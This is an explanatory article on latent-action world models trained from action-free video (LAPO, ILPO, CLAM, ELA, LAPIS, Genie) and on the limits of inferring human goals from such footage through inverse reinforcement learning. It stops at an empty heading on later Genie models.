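# Latent-action world models learned from action-free video, and what they allow us to infer about human goals

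## Inferring goals from behaviour, and what video leaves out

A latent-action world model is a machine-learning model that learns from video how a scene changes in response to what someone in it does. It learns from *action-free video*, which comes with no record of the controls, commands or movements that produced the behaviour shown. The model instead infers a *latent action* from the frames before and after a change. This is a small code that lets the model predict the later frame from the earlier one. Researchers build these models mostly to train robots and game-playing agents.

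The same recordings are also evidence about what people want. One of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles for building beneficial machines is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020). Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual technique for inferring preferences from behaviour, but most of its methods assume that the actions have been recorded.

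### The parts of a decision

A woman works on the fourth floor of an office building. Every morning she arrives on the ground floor and can climb the stairs or call the lift. The standard mathematical description of her situation is a Markov decision process.

The *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, such as which floor she is on and whether the lift works. The *action* is what she chooses to do, such as walking to the stairs or pressing the button. The *transition function* $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given state $s$ and action $a$. Pressing the button very probably leads to the fourth floor if the lift works, and leaves her in the lobby if it doesn't. The *reward function* $R$ assigns each step a number for how good she considers it. She may hate waiting, for example, and she may like or hate exercise. The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between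 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. Her *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that she takes each action in each state.

An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected discounted total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

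$Q^*(s,a)$ is the total she can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Its running example is a self-driving car that has to merge onto a crowded freeway and could learn how drivers trade speed against safety from recordings of earlier merges.

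If the aim is only to copy behaviour, a wrong reward function does no harm as long as it produces the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this use from trying to understand what the demonstrator wants, where a wrong reward is a wrong answer. A wrong reward also gives bad predictions when the surroundings change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this as their reason for wanting the specific reward that an agent faces. If the woman's firm moves to a building with an escalator, we need her reward function rather than her old policy to predict what she will do.

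Behaviour underdetermines reward because many different reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this "degeneracy" a central concern of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. To infer reward from behaviour, a method needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent's reward function produces its behaviour. Three such models are common.

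The simplest assumption is that the agent is optimal, meaning that no other policy does better than the one it follows. This is strict for people, since a single lapse contradicts it.

Boltzmann rationality allows for lapses. The agent takes better actions more often, with probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how reliable the agent is. At $\beta=0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she settles on the best action. The sum in the denominator runs over every action she could have taken.

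Under the third model, maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is there for a statistical reason, not because people are thought to value randomness. Among all the distributions that fit the data, one should pick the one that assumes the least beyond it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices given what she knows when she makes them, from the entropy of a whole trajectory, which also includes randomness in the environment. The resulting policy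 has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, but its $Q$ also includes the future bonuses and accounts for the agent's own future randomness.

Skalse and Abate call all three models very simple compared with the real relation between a person's preferences and actions, and they cite observable differences between human data and data generated from the models. This mismatch would exist even with perfect records of every action.

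### Why the roads not taken matter

Suppose the woman takes the stairs on nine mornings out of ten. Does she like climbing stairs?

Measure reward in minutes. Every minute of travel costs her 1, the stairs take 3 minutes, the lift takes $L$ minutes, and the climb itself is worth some unknown $w$, which may be negative. Treat the trip as a single Boltzmann-rational choice with $\beta=1$. Odds of nine to one then mean that the stairs beat the lift by $\ln 9\approx 2.2$, so

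$$(w-3)-(-L)\approx 2.2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w\approx 5.2-L.$$

If the lift takes one minute, $w$ is about $+4.2$, and she likes the climb enough to give up four minutes for it. If there is a queue and the lift takes ten minutes, $w$ is about $-4.8$, and she dislikes the climb a good deal. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the sign of the inferred preference depends entirely on how long the lift would have taken.

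The same dependence shows up in the general theory. For an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives Ng and Russell's condition on the chosen action $a_1$:

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

where $V(s')$ is the expected discounted total from state $s'$ onwards. The right-hand side is all about actions the agent didn't take.

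For an agent of the maximum-entropy kind, Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with a policy are exactly those of the form

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

with one freely chosen number $v(s)$ for each state. The count of unknowns makes this plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but a policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free. So even someone who knows the policy and the transition function perfectly can't pin the reward down, and someone who has the wrong $T$ will generally be searching the wrong family of rewards.

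The goals we infer from a choice also depend on which options we assume the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheap one next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

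Classical inverse reinforcement learning takes the state space, the action set and the transition probabilities as inputs, as Arora and Doshi set out, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well those inputs describe the demonstrator's real situation. Later work relaxes some of these requirements. The method in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) does not need a known transition function, and it matches or beats most of the methods it is compared with that do, but its data still include actions as well as states.

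Recording the demonstrator's actions doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a competent demonstrator avoids most of the bad ones. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that the set of rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour depends on the transition function at every state and action, which cannot be learned from data for actions that never occur in it. One can then at best learn two bounds on the set of compatible rewards, a smaller set inside it and a larger set that contains it.

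### What a video leaves out

Now replace the record of the woman's choices with footage from a camera in the lobby.

Video leaves out the actions themselves, meaning the moment-to-moment control behind a movement. A viewer can describe someone as taking the stairs, but that person was controlling her muscles, and the camera recorded only the result. The gap is more obvious in video games. When OpenAI introduced a system that learned to play Minecraft from online videos, it noted that such videos show what happened but not the exact sequence of mouse movements and key presses behind it. The problem is worse in robotics. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that videos of people lack action labels that a robot could execute, and that human motion doesn't map directly onto a robot's joints and controls.

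The video also leaves out which actions were available to her. It doesn't show whether she noticed the lift, whether an out-of-order sign was just outside the frame, or what would have happened if she had taken the lift. A human viewer fills these gaps from experience with lifts, but a model trained only on video has to fill them from other footage, if it can.

People want to use video regardless, mainly because there is so much of it. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the 2022 paper behind OpenAI's Minecraft system, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues found roughly 270,000 hours of Minecraft video by keyword search and kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage. They had to hire contractors to produce about 2,000 hours with the key presses recorded. Labels are also scarce for video of the physical world, where they depend on accurate reconstruction of hands and camera motion. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports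 that first-person human video improved later robot learning even without action labels, and that adding labelled data afterwards improved it further.

Online video is also useful for inferring goals because much of the behaviour in it is natural. A person who demonstrates a task in a laboratory is partly trying to do what the experimenter asked. Baker and colleagues may have seen an effect of this. As training on web video went on, their model got worse at predicting the contractors' play, perhaps because the contractors played differently, though a difference in how the videos looked could also explain it. Online video is also biased, since people choose what to film and upload, but it covers far more of ordinary life than any laboratory will. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) showed that a latent-action world model can learn from such natural footage alone.

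### Forward and inverse dynamics models

Two kinds of model connect actions to what a camera records. A *forward dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, so it is a learned approximation of the transition function. An *inverse dynamics model* infers the action from the observations before and after it by estimating $P(a\mid s,s')$.

Bayes' rule links the two:

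$$P(a\mid s,s')=\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}T(s'\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

An inverse model can identify an action with certainty, whatever the policy, only when no other action could have produced the same change. If the lift is dead, for example, a woman in the lobby will still be standing there whether or not she presses the button. The two transition probabilities are equal and cancel, so the inferred probability that she pressed it depends only on how often people press buttons. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, list this as a basic limit of inverse models, which assume that each change was caused by a unique or nearly unique action.

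The older way to recover actions from video was to train an inverse model on some data that included actions. In Torabi, Warnell and Stone's *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), an agent first acts at random and learns an inverse model from its own experience, then uses it to guess the demonstrator's actions and imitates those. Baker and colleagues scaled this up by training an inverse model on 1,962 hours of contractor play. It identified key presses in held-out play with 90.6% accuracy, and they used it to label the 70,000 hours from the web. *D2E* (2025) trained a single inverse model to label gameplay across many different games. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pixels to Keys* that a model can score well overall while missing rare actions.

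All of this requires recordings of true actions on a comparable set of controls. Such recordings are expensive to make for a keyboard, and they don't exist for most of what people do with their bodies. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) removed action labels from the first stage of learning, in which its method learns which latent action the demonstrator would take in each situation. The method then uses a limited amount of interaction with the environment to work out which true action each latent action stands for. Most latent-action models since then have trained an inverse model and a forward model together, where the inverse model passes the latent action to the forward model.

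Latent-action codes with no clear meaning can still be useful for building robots, provided some labelled robot data is available to translate them. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) improved robot manipulation with latent actions from human video. Its stated main limiting assumption is that such codes can become useful after this translation, even though they are not guaranteed to match what the robot can independently control. Inferring what the person in the video was trying to do is harder, because the code has to stand in for the person's own action, usually with no labels to check it against. Do the inferred actions match the ones the demonstrator actually chose or controlled, and if not, how does that affect the goals inferred from them?

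## How a latent action is inferred from two frames

*Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) introduced Latent Action Policies from Observation (LAPO), and many later latent-action models follow its pattern. LAPO first learns a code for each change in the video, then learns to predict which code comes next. It needs true actions or rewards only at the end, to turn the codes into real controls.

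### Two models with one loss

Write $o_t$ for the frame at time $t$. LAPO's inverse model sees the frames on both sides of a change and outputs a latent action $z_t$. Its forward model sees only the past and the latent action, and predicts the next frame:

$$z_t=f_{\text{inv}}(o_{t-1},o_t,o_{t+1}),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=f_{\text{fwd}}(o_{t-1},o_t,z_t).$$

The earlier frame $o_{t-1}$ is there for context, since a single still doesn't show which way something is already moving. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one:

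$$\mathcal L=\big\lVert \hat o_{t+1}-o_{t+1}\big\rVert^2 .$$

This loss contains no true actions, so the inverse model learns only by reducing the forward model's prediction error. Suppose a character in a game could have gone left or right and went left. If the code carries no information about the direction, the forward model can at best predict a blur of both outcomes. A code that distinguishes them lowers the error, so gradient descent trains the inverse model to encode the direction.

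The model can also minimize the prediction loss by copying the next frame. The inverse model sees that frame, so it can set $z_t=o_{t+1}$, and the forward model can output $z_t$ unchanged. The loss is then zero on any video, even one in which nobody acts. To prevent this, the method needs a bottleneck on $z_t$.

LAPO's bottleneck is *vector quantisation*, which rounds a vector to the nearest entry in a fixed-size list, or codebook, $c_1,\dots,c_m$. The inverse model outputs a vector $z$, and the forward model receives the closest $c_i$ instead. With $m$ entries, the inverse model can pass at most $\log_2 m$ bits about the future to the forward model. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in $z$ usually leaves the nearest entry the same. Training therefore passes the gradient back as if the rounding had not happened. It also moves each codebook entry towards the vectors that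 are rounded to it.

The forward model already has the current frame, so the code needs to carry only what is new in the next frame. Schmidt and Jiang reasoned that the true action describes this new information very efficiently, at least where each action has a single outcome. They therefore hypothesised that heavy compression would produce codes structured much like the true actions.

LAPO compresses its 128-number vector by splitting it into eight pieces and rounding each piece to one of 64 entries. This allows $64^8=2^{48}$ combinations, or 48 bits per step. A 64-by-64 colour frame takes about 98,000 bits to store, so the compressed vector can't hold a copy of it. But a choice among seven buttons takes fewer than three bits, which leaves most of the 48 bits free for other information.

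Schmidt and Jiang also trained a version without quantisation. It predicted the next frame much better, but the policies built on it did worse. Low prediction error therefore does not show that the latent actions are good, since some of the improvement can come from the code carrying more of the next frame's content.

### A sprite with three moves

In a simple example, a sprite sits on a row of ten squares with a plain background. At each step, the player moves it one square right, moves it one square left, or leaves it in place. Away from the edges, the player moves it right on 50% of steps, moves it left on 30%, and leaves it in place on 20%.

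Suppose the code has two values. Two of the three moves must then share a value, and the forward model will predict a weighted average of their two pictures. If those moves have frequencies $p$ and $q$, sharing adds a squared error proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. This expression equals 0.12 for left and stay, 0.14 for right and stay, and 0.19 for left and right. The best model therefore merges left with stay, and predicts a sprite that is 60% on the square to the left and 40% where it was. Which moves share a value depends on the player's habits as well as on the controls, because a player who stayed often and rarely went right would have produced a different merger from the same game.

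Three values allow perfect prediction with one code per move, but also with codes whose meaning depends on the sprite's position. Code 1 could mean "right" on odd squares and "left" on even ones, with code 2 the other way round, and the loss would still be zero because the forward model's input shows which square the sprite is on. Schmidt and Jiang accept that a code may stand for different true actions in different states. They use a limited codebook partly to encourage the model to reuse the same codes everywhere, but the loss doesn't require it.

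Even in the tidy solution, the code describes the sprite's movement, which can differ from the button the player pressed. If the player presses left when the sprite is on the leftmost square, nothing moves, and the inverse model outputs the code for "stay". *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* notes the same effect when an agent walks right into a wall, which looks like another type of action.

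Thirty codes are far more than the three moves need. The model might use several codes for the same move, or a separate code for each move from each square. It might also use ten codes to name the square on which the sprite lands, so that code 7 means "the sprite is now on square 7". Because the game has only ten possible frames, those ten codes are enough to transmit the next frame, which is the copying that the bottleneck was supposed to prevent. If a lamp in the corner flickered on its own, thirty codes would be enough to record that too.

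A suitable code size therefore depends on the number of distinct outcomes in the video, which nobody knows in advance for ordinary footage.

### From codes to a policy

LAPO uses the inverse model to label every transition in the recorded video with a latent action. It then trains a latent action policy $\pi$ to predict that latent action from the current frame alone, by minimising $\lVert \pi(o_t)-z_t\rVert^2$. The separate policy is needed because the inverse model takes the next frame as input, and that frame isn't available when choosing an action in a game. LAPO makes no further use of the forward model, but systems such as Genie keep it as a world model.

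Squared error works well when the demonstrator nearly always does the same thing in the same situation. If the player goes left half the time and right half the time from the same square, the best prediction under this loss is the average of the two codes, which may represent neither move. Reward inference often depends on these frequencies, such as a person taking the stairs on nine mornings out of ten. Recovering them would require counting the inferred codes or training a policy that outputs probabilities.

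The policy still produces codes where the game expects button presses. Schmidt and Jiang translate in two ways:

- *With a small labelled set.* A small network, the decoder, learns to map codes to true actions from a few hundred transitions for which the true action is known. The latent policy itself doesn't change.
- *With reinforcement learning.* They replace the last layer of the policy with one that outputs true actions, then let the agent play for reward. They freeze the layers that process the image and retrain the rest.

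### The Procgen experiments

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a level. For each game, they trained an expert for 50 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then recorded about 8 million frames of the expert's play and trained a separate LAPO model for each game on the frames without the actions. Because the expert was a program with a known set of actions, they could check LAPO's codes against the expert's real choices afterwards.

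When reinforcement learning was used to map latent actions to real ones, LAPO reached the expert's level on average within 4 million frames, while PPO trained from scratch reached 44% of that level. In eight games LAPO reached 80% of the expert's score within 300,000 frames, and in three it beat the expert. When a decoder was used instead, fewer than 256 labelled transitions were enough to match PPO's performance after 4 million frames. More labels helped up to a point, but scores levelled off below those achieved with reinforcement learning. Schmidt and Jiang attribute this to the decoder seeing only the latent code, which isn't enough to identify the right button if the same code means different buttons in different places.

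They also plotted the latent actions and coloured each point by the button the expert had pressed. In seven games, including Maze, BigFish and Chaser, the points formed clear clusters that matched the buttons. In five others, including CoinRun, Jumper and FruitBot, the clusters were fragmented. Most of the fragmented games show only the part of the level around the player, so each movement brings new scenery into view. The forward model has to predict that scenery, which the current frame doesn't contain, so training pushes the inverse model to encode it in the latent action.

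Some poor results don't show in the averages. In *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions*, Liu, Li and Zhao ran LAPO and several other methods on the same games but allowed only 100,000 steps of play. This is a harsher test of what the methods learned from video alone, because reinforcement learning has little time to make up for bad codes. The table gives some of their scores. ILPO is the method from *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*.

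| Game | Clusters in LAPO's codes | ILPO | PPO | LAPO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | clear | 4.2 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| BigFish | clear | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Chaser | clear | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| Jumper | fragmented | 3.1 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| FruitBot | fragmented | −2.0 | −1.9 | 0.5 | 29.9 |
| Bossfight | not classed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 11.6 |
| Leaper | not classed | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

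Averaged over all 16 games, LAPO reached 48% of the expert's score, against 22% for PPO, but it barely improved on PPO in Chaser, Bossfight and Leaper. The scores don't closely track how well the latent codes cluster by button. LAPO did well in Jumper despite fragmented codes, so a good score there doesn't prove that the codes match the buttons. Fragmented codes also don't seem to be the main reason for its poor result in Chaser, where the codes line up well with the buttons.

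Some of these games remain difficult for newer methods. *LAFP* (2026) trains the latent policy with flow matching, which can represent several likely codes instead of their average. It scored over 96% on CoinRun and Heist but under 30% on Caveflyer, Chaser, Climber and Dodgeball.

### ILPO and its collapse

ILPO came five years before LAPO and has no inverse model. It assumes a small set of discrete codes, and its forward model $G$ predicts a change in the observation for every one of them. Training corrects only the prediction that came closest to the change $\Delta_t$ that actually happened:

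$$\mathcal L_{\min}=\min_{z}\big\lVert \Delta_t-G(o_t,z)\big\rVert^2 .$$

ILPO corrects only the prediction closest to the actual next frame, which lets each code specialise. For an agent that moves along a line, one code can learn to predict a step of $+1$ and another a step of $-1$. If training corrected every prediction, the predictions would all drift to the same average.

Training can also go wrong from the start. Suppose the first code initially predicts a change of 0 and the second a change of 5. The first is closer to both $+1$ and $-1$, so only the first is corrected, and it stays somewhere between them. The second never changes, so one code stands for every move. *ILPO-MP* (2023) attributes this kind of collapse to bad starting values combined with a demonstrator that doesn't vary its behaviour. To prevent it, the method first sorts the observed transitions into clusters, then uses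 the clusters to guide the codes.

ILPO learns its policy at the same time by comparing the average prediction, weighted by the probability of each code, with the next observation:

$$\mathcal L_{\exp}=\Big\lVert o_{t+1}-\sum_z \pi(z\mid o_t)\,G(o_t,z)\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $G$ now stands for the predicted next observation. Schmidt and Jiang object that the average can be right when the individual predictions are wrong. There is a related trouble for anyone who wants to know how often the demonstrator chose each move. If the observation is just a position, an agent that goes right 80% of the time and left 20% has an average change of $+0.6$. So does one that goes right 60% of the time and otherwise stays put. The loss can't tell the two apart, although they suggest quite different preferences. With full images the three outcomes are different pictures and the mixture does reveal the proportions,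 provided the model has learned the pictures correctly.

ILPO learned to balance a pole on a cart and to swing up a two-part pendulum as well as the expert did, after taking fewer than 100 steps itself. It did worse with a single code. On CoinRun, a platform game with seven actions, it did better with five codes than with seven, probably because the demonstrator rarely used some of the actions, such as moving left. Using five codes makes sense for imitation, but an observer would be wrong to treat them as the player's full set of options.

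ILPO's success on CoinRun was on individual levels. Schmidt and Jiang reproduced it on one level, but found that ILPO consistently collapsed when the data covered the full range of levels. It also collapsed in several other Procgen games, and where it didn't, it gave no advantage over learning from scratch. LAPO avoids this failure because its inverse model computes one code from what actually happened, whereas ILPO has to list every possible outcome in advance, with no guarantee that each gets its own code.

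### Learning the codes and the controls together

LAPO's codes transfer much less well to robot arms, whose commands are continuous numbers rather than button presses. *CLAM* (Liang, Czempin and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two simulated walking tasks and four simulated manipulation tasks. On average, LAPO scored 0.13 and CLAM scored 0.83, compared with 0.87 for imitation using the expert's true actions. CLAM does not round its latent actions, and it trains the decoder alongside the latent-action model, so that a small amount of labelled data shapes the latent actions from the beginning. The labelled data was mostly aimless or poor play, which is easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

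Liu and colleagues saw a similar divide between Procgen games and continuous control. Their method adjusts its latent actions during play, using the true actions the agent has just taken. Without this adjustment, performance fell a little in Procgen and enormously in continuous control. Video alone seems to produce latent actions that are fairly usable for games with a few buttons, but not for continuous control of a body.

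*ELA* (Hsu and Stone, 2026) extends joint training to three parts: the latent-action model, the policy that predicts its codes, and the decoder that turns codes into robot commands. This is meant to make latent actions easy both to predict from the current image and to decode into movement.

Simply training on all the losses together makes the codes collapse. The policy's loss is the gap between the predicted code and the inferred one, and the easiest way to close it is to make every inferred code the same. ELA therefore alternates between updating the latent-action model with the policy fixed and updating the policy with the latent-action model fixed. In both passes, it pulls the policy's internal features towards those of a fixed, pretrained image model, which gives the two parts a common reference that neither can change. Removing this alignment cut the success rate from 0.83 to 0.45 on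 a subset of tasks.

Hsu and Stone tested ELA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks for a simulated robot. Each task had 50 demonstrations, only five of which included the robot's commands.

| Base method | Alone | With ELA |
|---|---|---|
| Unified World Model | 19% | 59% |
| Diffusion Policy | 31% | 54% |

The first row is the fairer comparison, because Unified World Model could also learn from the 45 demonstrations that lack commands. Diffusion Policy can't use them, so its gain includes the benefit of simply having more data.

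Hsu and Stone also tested ELA on a real robot arm, using ten labelled robot demonstrations and 40 videos of people for each of five tasks. ELA succeeded in 70% of trials and Diffusion Policy in 48%. Three published latent-action models, each trained on more than a million recordings, succeeded in 8% to 27%. ELA did not help with opening an oven door, where it succeeded in 30% of trials against 35%. With 20 trials per task, that is a difference of one trial, but ELA made large gains on the other tasks. They think the door demands more precise control than their inverse model can recover from ordinary human video.

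ELA rounds its codes, as LAPO does, so rounding alone can't explain the poor results that Liang and colleagues got from LAPO. ELA's success rate still depends on how many values each part of the code can take. It succeeded in 47% of trials on two LIBERO tasks with 625 values, 83% with 6,561, and 57% with 16,807.

Joint training helps with inferring goals because the labels tie the codes to real commands, but these are the robot's commands, not the ones that moved the person's arm. Training that favours predictable codes may also discard the variation in a person's choices that reward inference relies on.

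### Learning from poor demonstrations

All of these policies imitate, so they can't be much better than the behaviour in the video unless reinforcement learning improves them afterwards. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* whether a latent-action policy could improve on poor demonstrations.

LAPIS considers only latent action codes that the recordings contain in similar situations. Searching all possible codes for the one with the highest estimated value tends to fail, because the search drifts towards codes that correspond to nothing the robot can do in its current position, and the decoder turns these into some other movement. LAPIS scores each recorded transition by how much it helps to reach a given goal, keeps the high-scoring ones and trains a policy on those. The policy can represent several separate good options without averaging them.

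LAPIS was tested on simulated tasks in which the agent receives an image of the goal. With true actions for 5% of the recordings, it moved a single cube to its target in 62% of attempts. Plain imitation of the same latent actions succeeded in 4%, and the best rival that also used them, an offline reinforcement-learning method called HIQL, succeeded in 56%. LAPIS was ahead on all five manipulation tasks, but behind HIQL in guiding a four-legged robot through a medium-sized maze (49% against 89%). Almost every method failed in the largest maze. With only 1% of the recordings labelled, LAPIS still moved the single cube to its target in 50% of attempts, while four other methods for learning with few labels got no higher than 4% on any task.

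This matters for human video, most of which doesn't show experts. But LAPIS is given the goal and works out how to reach it. Inferring an unknown goal from what a person did is the reverse problem, so LAPIS's success is only indirect evidence about whether goals can be inferred this way.

### What a working translation proves

When a translated policy plays well, the latent actions must have kept enough information to choose a good true action in most of the situations that arise. How much of the performance is due to the latent actions depends on the method of translation. In LAPO's reinforcement-learning route, the agent retrains part of its network on real rewards, so it could be benefiting from good visual features even if the latent actions were a poor match for the true ones. The decoder results are stronger evidence, because the latent policy stays fixed and 256 labelled transitions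 are too few to learn one of these games from scratch. However, they only matched the performance of PPO after 4 million steps, which is less than half the expert's.

Neither result requires one code per action. In the sprite game, a decoder can play perfectly from three codes, one for each move, or from thirty codes with many duplicates. If it also sees the current frame, it can play perfectly from codes for the square where the sprite lands. Schmidt and Jiang found duplicates in BigFish too, with four clusters of latent actions for each true action, probably because the same button has different effects in different parts of the game.

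Ki and colleagues measured the mismatch directly on the single-cube task. They took latent actions from one state and searched for robot movements that would produce the same latent action from another state, but in 73% of cases they found nothing close enough. A longer search might have found more matches. True actions don't have this problem, because a robot can send the same command to its motors from any position. A latent action describes a particular change, which may be impossible from another state.

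For 95% of the outcomes sampled, at least two substantially different sequences of commands led to nearly the same result. An inverse model that receives only the result assigns these sequences the same latent action.

This is usually harmless for a robot, since either sequence will do the job, but it matters more if the person cared which one they used. Ki and colleagues prove that, when each action has a single outcome and the reward depends only on the states before and after, the best policy over the recorded latent actions is also the best over the recorded true actions. The guarantee does not hold if the reward also depends on the action itself. For example, someone may lift a cup with a tight, tiring grip or a relaxed one, and the cup may end up in the same place in the next frame. If the two grips look alike on camera, they share a latent action, and the video does not show the difference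 in effort that might have made the person prefer one.

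## World models steered by latent actions

LAPO needs its forward model only during training. A latent-action world model keeps it afterwards, because a forward model can also predict what would follow from an action that nobody took. Google DeepMind's *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) was the first large model of this kind. It learned from internet video of side-view platform games, with no record of what the players pressed, yet it can turn a single picture into a playable game.

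### How Genie works

Genie has three parts:

- The *video tokenizer* compresses each frame into symbols, or tokens, from a list of 1,024, and turns tokens back into pictures. Tokens are much cheaper to predict than pixels.
- The *latent action model* works much like LAPO's pair of networks, but it uses all the frames so far and has only eight codes to choose from.
- The *dynamics model* is the world model itself. It predicts the tokens of the next frame from the earlier tokens and the codes.

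Bruce and colleagues trained the tokenizer first, then trained the latent action model and the dynamics model together. They blocked the dynamics model's gradients from reaching the codes, so only the latent action model's prediction error shaped them. They also gave the latent action model raw pixels, because a version that used tokens produced codes with less influence on the video. The tokenizer had probably discarded some information about movement.

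At play time, only the latent action model's codebook remains, a table of eight vectors. The player supplies a starting image and, at each step, a number from 0 to 7. The dynamics model uses the vector for that number and the frames so far to predict the next frame, which is then added to those frames for the next step.

A new player has to find out what each of the eight codes does, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. In their examples, a given code had the same effect from different starting images, and some codes clearly meant left, right, jump or do nothing. More codes brought some benefit but made the model harder for people to play, which is partly why they chose a small number. Because eight was a design choice, it is weak evidence of how many different things the players in the videos could do.

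A keyword search returned 55 million 16-second clips for training. The team rated 10,000 by hand, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to remove poor clips, such as those showing menus or streamers' faces. This left 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours. A test model trained on this smaller set made better video than one trained on all the clips. The filter probably improved the latent action codes too, since the buttons a streamer presses don't determine how their face moves.

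The full model has 10.7 billion parameters, with 10.1 billion in the dynamics model and only 300 million in the latent action model. It keeps 16 frames in memory, or 1.6 seconds of video, and generates about one frame per second. Bruce and colleagues also trained a 2.5-billion-parameter version on recordings of robot arms, without using the recorded commands. Some of its codes consistently corresponded to movements down, up and left.

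### What the controllability score measures

To measure how much the codes matter, Bruce and colleagues generate each test video twice. The first version uses the codes that the latent action model inferred from the real video, and the second uses random codes. They compare both with the real frame $x_t$, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image similarity that rises as the squared error falls:

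$$\Delta_t\text{PSNR}=\text{PSNR}(x_t,\hat x_t)-\text{PSNR}(x_t,\hat x'_t)=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{error with random codes}}{\text{error with inferred codes}}.$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the frame generated with the inferred codes and $\hat x'_t$ is the one generated with random codes. The paper reports the score at the fourth frame. If the codes don't affect the dynamics model's output, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. A 2.5-billion-parameter Genie scored 1.91 on platform games, so its error was about 1.55 times as large with random codes as with inferred ones.

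A high score means that the codes change the output and that the inferred codes bring it closer to the real video. It doesn't mean that the codes match the player's buttons, because the formula doesn't include the buttons. In the sprite game, the codes' meanings could swap between odd and even squares. The inferred codes would still reproduce every frame perfectly, and random codes would still put the sprite in the wrong place, so the score would be infinite, just as it is for codes that mean "left", "right" and "stay" everywhere.

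In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) point out that a code that merely copies the next frame also gets an infinite score. Their comparisons show that the score is a poor guide to how useful the codes are. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, LAPO's codes scored 9.1 and CLAW's 8.3, but planning with CLAW reached the goal in 68% of attempts, against 47% with LAPO.

### Labelling a game that Genie had not been trained on

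A better test of what the codes mean is whether they can be mapped to real button presses. Bruce and colleagues ran this test on CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly absent from Genie's training videos. They used Genie's latent action model, without further training, to label videos of an expert program playing the game, then trained a latent action policy on the labels.

To turn codes into button presses, they took a small set of expert play labelled with the true actions and listed the actions that accompanied each code. When the policy chose a code, the program drew an action at random from that code's list. With 200 labelled samples, this policy solved as many levels as one trained directly on the expert's true actions. Both policies played 100 levels, and the team averaged the results over five training runs.

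The translation step doesn't use the screen, so a code whose meaning changed from place to place would often have produced the wrong button. The result is therefore good evidence that Genie's codes have fairly stable meanings within CoinRun. LAPO did worse there, with fragmented clusters.

This is still weaker than a one-to-one match between codes and buttons, because each code's list can contain several actions. Picking one at random works well enough if the actions are nearly interchangeable for finishing the level, but the code gives no information about why the player chose one of them over another.

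### Later Genie models

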